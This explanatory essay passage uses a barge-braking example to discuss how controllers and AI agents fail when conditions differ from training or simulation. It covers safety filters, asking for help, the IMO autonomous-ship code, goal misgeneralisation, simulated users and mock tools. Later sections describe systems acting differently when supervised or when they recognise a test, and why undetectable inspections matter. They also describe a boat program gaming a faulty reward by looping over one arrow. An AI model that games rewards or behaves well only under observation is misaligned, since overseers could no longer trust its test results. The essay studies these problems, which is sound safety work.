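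An alarm therefore needs a fallback that can still succeed when it takes over. Engineers often make the fallback much simpler than the main controller, so that they can prove what it will do. For the barge, it could be a single rule that orders full reverse as soon as the distance to the quay is no greater than

$$\frac{1.5 \times 175{,}000\; v^2}{2 \times 7{,}000} = 18.75\,v^2$$

A short physics calculation proves that this rule stops the barge with any cargo up to 50% of the barge's mass, whatever the learned controller was doing before. The proof assumes that the engine delivers its full 7,000 N immediately. Like training on the full range of cargoes, the rule makes an empty barge brake from 75 m.

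### A filter that shares the mistake

A safety filter checks each command before the ship carries it out. It might allow a command only if the barge could still stop afterwards:

$$d' \ge \frac{\hat{m}\,v'^2}{2F}$$

Here $d'$ and $v'$ are the distance and speed after the command, and $\hat{m}$ is the mass that the filter assumes. If the designer copies $\hat{m}$ from the simulator, the filter allows the barge to coast at 2 m/s until it is 50 m from the quay. The controller brakes at 52 m, so the filter does not intervene. Ten seconds later, the barge with 30% extra mass has 33.5 m left, and the filter calculates that the barge needs 35.8 m to stop. The filter now blocks every command except full reverse, which the controller has already ordered.

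If a controller and a filter each failed on 1% of approaches for unrelated reasons, they would fail together on only one approach in 10,000. The barge's filter does not reduce the collision rate, because every cargo that makes the controller fail also makes the filter fail. The action mask on Cui and colleagues' vessel has a comparable weakness, since its check does not account for how slowly a heavy vessel turns.

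The filter becomes useful when it gets the mass from another source. If the crew read the draught marks to within 5%, the filter could assume the highest mass consistent with the reading. With an exact reading, it would make a barge with 30% extra mass brake about 68 m from the quay and stop with about 3 m to spare. With a reading 5% too low, it would let the barge coast until it was 65 m from the quay, which is only just enough distance to stop, so the designer should add a small margin.

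### Asking a person for help

Designers can also train a filter, or train several controllers and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tried both in an early study, *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*. Their first test was a small grid in which a program had to reach a goal without stepping on a square of lava. A program trained on 1,000 grids with a standard learning algorithm still stepped on lava in unfamiliar ones.

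Averaging the estimates of nine separately trained networks significantly reduced these catastrophes. A classifier that had learned which moves to block from the deaths in training also reduced them significantly. With more than 100 training grids, however, the program with the classifier reached the goal less often than the standard program, possibly because the classifier blocked too many safe moves.

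The researchers then tried CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin. Combining five controllers did not significantly reduce the number of falls into lava, though it helped slightly when the controllers had trained on only ten levels. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the results differ because of how soon death follows a mistake. In the grid, a wrong move is fatal one step later. In CoinRun, the character jumps and lands in the lava several steps later, and it cannot turn back in mid-air. The barge has the same problem, with a delay of tens of seconds.

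They also tested whether the program could tell when to call a person. The alarm depended on

$$U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the five networks' predictions of future reward, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. With ten training levels, including the disagreement $\sigma$ made it easier to predict a death one step ahead. It helped less when the program had to predict ten steps ahead or had trained on 25 levels. But one step before it lands in lava, the character is already in the air, so a person who took over then could not save it.

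All the levels had the same rules of movement, so the study did not test uncertain dynamics. Disagreement between controllers would probably give little warning on the barge, because five controllers trained on the nominal barge would all have been 60 m from the quay at 2 m/s many times and would agree to carry on. They might start to disagree once the barge was moving too fast for its position, but by then the barge would already be braking.

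Later methods for deciding when a robot should ask for help are better, but they do not yet solve this problem. *INSIGHT* (2025) examined robot controllers that turn camera images and written instructions into movements, and used the controller's uncertainty about its output to decide when to ask. The uncertainty mostly predicted the need for help better than chance, but it became less reliable when test conditions differed from training, and in one such comparison it did no better than guessing. Another method, conformal prediction, sets its alarm threshold from past cases and assumes that new ones will be similar. Under changed conditions it still caught most of the cases that needed help, but raised so many false alarms that its overall accuracy was close to chance.

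The most encouraging results come from *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), in which a program learns when an exploring robot should alert its operator. In offline simulation, robots explored 7.7 m² more after a person stepped in than in closely matched situations where they carried on alone (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0 m²). The learned program also did better than alarms based on a fixed threshold. However, these results measure progress in exploration, so they don't show whether asking for help prevents harm. *YRC-Bench* (2025) provides a common set of simulated tasks for comparing such methods, in which a program decides at every step whether to hand control to an expert and must limit how much it uses that help.

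### The international code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships in May 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code took effect on 1 July 2026. Both that document and the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) describe the code as non-mandatory. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032.

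The provisions of IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) are recommendations for now. The code calls for detailed simulation, followed by tests of components, their integration and whole systems. Simulation can form part of the evidence but "should not replace full-scale testing". A ship can begin operating during its trials under a provisional certificate that limits it to a particular area and period, but only after its separate systems have passed their tests and the authorities have accepted any simulation results. The code also calls for extra protection during the trials.

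The designers define an envelope of conditions in which the ship can operate safely. If the ship leaves the envelope, it should enter a planned fallback state that engineers can test. Riskier ships should have more than one independent fallback. People must also be able to override the navigation system immediately, by means that don't depend on it. The code asks designers to consider events that could disable several systems at once, and to rely mainly on independent layers of protection. A filter that took its mass value from the controller's simulator would be hard to defend under that provision.

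The code's standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, and the national authority agrees with the applicant how to assess it. The testing provisions set no minimum number of trials or maximum failure rate. The code lists displacement in ballast and at full load among the factors designers should consider. It also recommends that each autonomous system be able to detect whether it is operating within the conditions it was designed for. To do so, the barge would need a draught sensor or a test push well away from the quay.

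## Do other AI systems fail in the same way when conditions change?

Designers also use simplified environments to train and test programs that play games, browse websites or answer customers' questions. Any difference between training conditions and conditions in use is called a distribution shift. Some failures under distribution shift closely resemble the barge's. In others, the system stays competent but does the wrong thing. A language model may also behave differently simply because it recognises that it is being tested.

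### A bridge that moved by one square

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test problems from the AI laboratory DeepMind, contains one of the closest parallels that doesn't involve physics. In this problem, a program moves one square at a time across a grid and has to cross a bridge over a lake of lava. It loses 1 point per step, gains 50 for reaching the goal, and has at most 100 steps. It trains on a single map, and in the test the bridge is one square higher or lower.

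Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each. They repeated the training 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. On the test maps, Rainbow scored −72.5 on average and A2C −78.5. A program that reached the goal in 10 steps would score about 40, and one that wandered until time ran out would score −100. Some programs ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

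The input to these programs listed the contents of every square, so it included what had changed, whereas the barge's controller can't observe its cargo. But the lava had never moved during training, so the programs could do well there by memorising a route. The algorithms date from 2017 and used small networks, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

Leike and colleagues suggest two remedies. A program could observe the lava and steer around it, or it could stay as far from the lava as the training map allows, to leave a margin for error. They ruled out training on many maps because the test map would then no longer be unfamiliar. Training on many maps is also not always enough. Kenton and colleagues' standard program still stepped on lava after training on 1,000 grids.

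### Competent at the wrong task

The loaded barge's controller still brakes for the quay, but too late for the barge to stop. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of error a failure of capability and distinguishes it from goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills under new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

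Their main example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin. In their training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The program earned 10 points for reaching it and none for anything else. After training, it reliably reached the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the program still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, heading for the coin and heading right had earned the same reward, so the program could not learn from the reward which of them mattered.

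The standard training used 100,000 levels with different layouts, which taught the program to run and jump but not that the coin was the goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2,000 of those levels (2%) greatly reduced the failure, and more random placement reduced it further. Programs trained without any randomly placed coins still missed the coin somewhat less often than a program that couldn't see it would have, so they did not ignore it completely.

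A little variety doesn't always work so well. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner. The program kept using the location as a guide until that region was quite large. In another maze, the program had learned to find a yellow line, but nothing in its training determined whether colour or shape should count. When it was offered a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

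Extra margin helps the barge because its controller has learned the right task but runs out of room. Suppose instead that every simulated berth had a red light beside it, and the controller had learned to stop at red lights. With 25 m of extra braking distance, it would stop safely with any cargo in its training range, but it would stop at the wrong quay if the red light was there. Training on more cargoes wouldn't help either. The designer would have to include some berths with no red light and some red lights away from berths.

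A test push can't correct this error. Pushing the barge reveals its mass, which affects how it moves, but not where the owner wants it to stop. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop and then finds a vase there. Its training doesn't determine whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral, so the robot needs that information from someone else.

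Plaut and his collaborators let the CoinRun program call a mentor, who then took over for the rest of the level. Calling when no action had a high probability worked fairly well, as did calling at random with a fixed probability at each step. More sophisticated methods, including ensembles, did no better than calling in randomly chosen levels. Random calling at each step is more likely to bring in the mentor in levels that take a long time, which is useful when the program has already missed the coin. Plaut points out that this method works only because running to the wrong place does no harm in this game.

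The word "goal" can suggest more than the evidence supports. Langosco and colleagues define it through behaviour, by asking whether a path $\tau$ looks more like the pursuit of some goal or the output of a fixed rule that links observations to actions. If the two explanations are equally likely beforehand, the probability of the first is

$$P(\text{goal-directed} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

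where $p_{\text{agt}}$ averages the probability of the path over possible goals and $p_{\text{dev}}$ averages it over possible rules. On a small grid, a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position scored 0.9999. One that wandered at random until it met a memorised route scored 0.067. The researchers constructed these paths themselves, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger systems.

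Another of their tests shows that different parts of a program can learn different substitutes for the intended goal. The CoinRun program had one component that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. When the researchers let the character walk through the wall at the end of the level, the estimate was highest just before the wall, but the character kept going through the wall all 114 times.

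### Simulated customers and copied websites

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a database or clicking a button. Developers often test these agents with a second language model that plays the user. This is cheaper than hiring people, but the simulated user may behave differently from a real one.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared how well an AI agent served real and simulated users on 165 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. The same agent, which used the language model GPT-5.2, served 451 human participants and 31 simulated users. It completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulated users, completing 77.8% with the easiest. Because 77.8% is the highest of many results, the difference between it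 and 63.6% overstates the typical gap.

The simulated customers were more polite than the human participants, gave more information at once and complained less. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of messages were polite, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. An agent that has only dealt with such customers has had little practice with vague or impatient ones. But the human participants were also playing a role from written instructions, so people with real bookings might behave differently from both groups. Four models fine-tuned to imitate people produced lower success rates than the human participants did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions, not to greater realism.

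The tests' definition of success was also questionable. The agent passes if the final state of a database matches the expected one. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that this check marked as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those marked as successes. Neither judgement is always right. A customer, for example, can't see whether the agent changed the correct booking.

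An average can hide errors in both directions. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent using GPT-4o on 18 shopping tasks, chosen so that three fell at each of six success rates with simulated users, from 0% to 100%. The simulated average was therefore 50%. With participants in the United States, the agent averaged a similar 45.2%, but the success rates at each level differed from the simulated ones by an average of 15.1 percentage points. On tasks it had never completed with simulated users, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, while on tasks it had completed 60% of the time, its success rate fell to 39%.

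Chance explains some of the improvement on the hardest tasks. The researchers ran each task five times to set its difficulty level, and an agent that succeeds one time in five will fail all five runs about a third of the time. Chance doesn't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because repeating tasks at that level with the same simulated user should give a result closer to the benchmark's overall average of 68%.

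Changing only the language model that simulated the customer also changed the agent's success rate, from 67.0% to 75.9% on the full set of 115 shopping tasks. Among real users, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated results were also less accurate for the second group. Testing with a single simulated customer therefore has the same problem as training a controller on a single barge.

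Copied websites allow a similar comparison. *WebHarbor* (2026) describes working replicas of 153 websites. Four agents each attempted tasks on the live sites in an existing benchmark and on replicas of the same sites:

| Agent | Success on live sites | Success on replicas |
|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 66.4% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% |

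All four agents did better on the replicas than on the live websites, but some of the gap is unrelated to their abilities. About 22% of the live benchmark's tasks were out of date because the websites had changed, and some sites block automated visitors. The agents ranked in the same order on both benchmarks, which is useful for choosing between them, although two rankings of four agents would match by chance one time in 24.

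The same project also provides evidence against the idea that training in simulation produces worse agents. Its researchers trained a small agent further using only replicas of websites, while another team had trained the same starting model on live websites. On live sites whose replicas were kept out of training, the replica-trained agent succeeded in 81.2% of tasks and the other in 74.1%. On a second live benchmark, the figures were 70.4% and 67.0%. So replicas can be good for training even when they give test scores that are too high. Similarly, a controller can perform much worse in reality than in simulation and still do at least as well as the alternatives.

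The replica-trained agent practised on 123 different sites, which resembles domain randomisation, and many of its tasks involved logging in or making bookings. Those tasks may have helped more than the replicas themselves. The live-trained agent's scores came from the earlier team's paper, and the websites may have changed between the two tests. *WebHarbor* reports only one trained model, which is enough to show that replica training can work but too little to show that it generally works better.

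### Tools that only pretend to work

Many agents also use tools that send messages, change records or spend money. Developers usually replace these with mock services, which accept the same requests and return plausible answers without carrying the requests out. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) argues that such services are an adequate substitute because the interface determines the skills an agent needs. By this reasoning, an agent that can write a valid request to a mock email service can also write one to the real service. The paper's mock services also return errors on a quarter of requests, to test whether agents recover.

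This argument is convincing for composing requests but less so for what happens afterwards. When Batista and colleagues trained their catamaran's controller without the rate limit, the simulated motors accepted the same commands as the real ones but responded to them differently. *ClawsBench* (2026) checked mock services against recorded responses from real accounts and lists comparable differences. For example, in some mocks a request to change something had different side effects than it had in the real service, and some mocks returned a fixed value where the real service would calculate one. An agent that relied on either could pass the test but fail with the real service.

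*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a more limited use of simulation at Nubank, a digital bank. Batches of 100 simulated customer conversations take less than ten minutes and have exposed failed tool requests and a faulty server configuration. The bank must then evaluate changes with real customers before deciding whether to adopt them, because the mock tools don't test delays, lasting changes to records or the behaviour of the systems behind them.

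### When a system recognises a test

The barge's controller receives only a position and a speed, which don't show whether the water is real or simulated. It trained only in simulation, so training gave it no reason to act differently on real water. Its test results can mislead the designer about how it will handle a heavier barge, but it can't behave well just because someone is testing it.

Another of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds shows how a system could learn to behave differently when it is supervised. The program can take a short route across a forbidden square or a longer route around it. A supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the program can see when. It loses 30 points for crossing the square if the supervisor is present and none otherwise. Both algorithms learned to take the short route when the supervisor was absent. They could learn this without understanding supervision,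 because the supervisor's presence was visible and affected the reward. Leike and colleagues compare the problem to diesel cars whose engines behaved differently during emissions tests.

A language model receives far more information about its surroundings than a ship's controller does. An implausible customer or a service that always returns the same value might reveal that a conversation is a test. If the model then behaves differently, a run of tests without failures is much weaker evidence that it will work in real use. Suppose a model fails in 1% of real cases but never in a test that it recognises. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will fail in only 0.1% of all tests. Ruling out a 1% failure rate normally takes about 300 tests without a failure, but here it would take about 3,000, and no number would be enough if the model recognised every test.

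*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) measures how easily a language model can tell simulated behaviour from real behaviour. Its method includes simulating employees' sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A judge based on GPT-5.4 receives the beginning of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and has to pick the real one. An accuracy of 50% means it can't tell them apart. The researchers used the judge to improve their simulator over eight rounds.

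This tests how realistic the simulation is, not whether the model being evaluated suspects a test and changes its behaviour. A realistic simulation is still useful, because the method's largest prediction errors occurred where the simulated environment poorly matched the real one, as with the barge.

Another approach is to inspect behaviour in actual use. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections, so that a system always has a reason to behave as if someone were watching. These inspections work only if the system can't detect them.

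### Is every failure in use a distribution shift?

Plaut argues that many safety failures involve distribution shifts. He reasons that developers would not normally deploy a system that had behaved badly in training, so if it behaves badly later, something has probably changed. He cites software that detected pneumonia less accurately in X-rays from unfamiliar hospitals, and a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian partly because it failed to identify someone crossing away from a crosswalk. He also counts requests designed to get around a language model's safeguards, and the change from supervised to unsupervised operation, as distribution shifts.

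The term is defined so broadly that it covers failures that share a pattern but may need different remedies. A heavier cargo and an absent supervisor are both changes in conditions. More varied training can prepare a controller for the heavier cargo. But if training penalises a system only when a supervisor is present, adding more supervised and unsupervised episodes could make it better at telling the two situations apart.

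Some systems fail even when conditions stay the same. In another of the gridworlds, a boat earns 3 points whenever it enters a square marked with an arrow in the arrow's direction. The designers wanted it to complete laps, but it can earn as much by moving back and forth over one arrow, and both algorithms learned to do that. Training in a perfect copy of the real course would give the same result, because the fault is in the reward. Goal misgeneralisation is a different problem, since the CoinRun program's reward was correct and the program scored badly on it once the coin moved.

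Leike and colleagues think that faulty rewards deserve higher priority than problems such as the moved bridge. A system that copes better with change receives more reward, so it has an incentive to improve, but it has no incentive to correct a faulty reward. The incentive to cope with a change affects training only if that change occurs during training. The barge's controller would have received more reward for leaving a wider margin on a loaded barge, but it couldn't learn this because it never trained on one.

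Plaut acknowledges exceptions to his account, including breaches of privacy and harm caused together by systems that are each safe alone. Other failures were already present in training, where developers accepted them or missed them because they were rare. For example, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in 10,000 tests. In a service that handles a million conversations a day, it would occur about ten times, even if those conversations were exactly like the tests.
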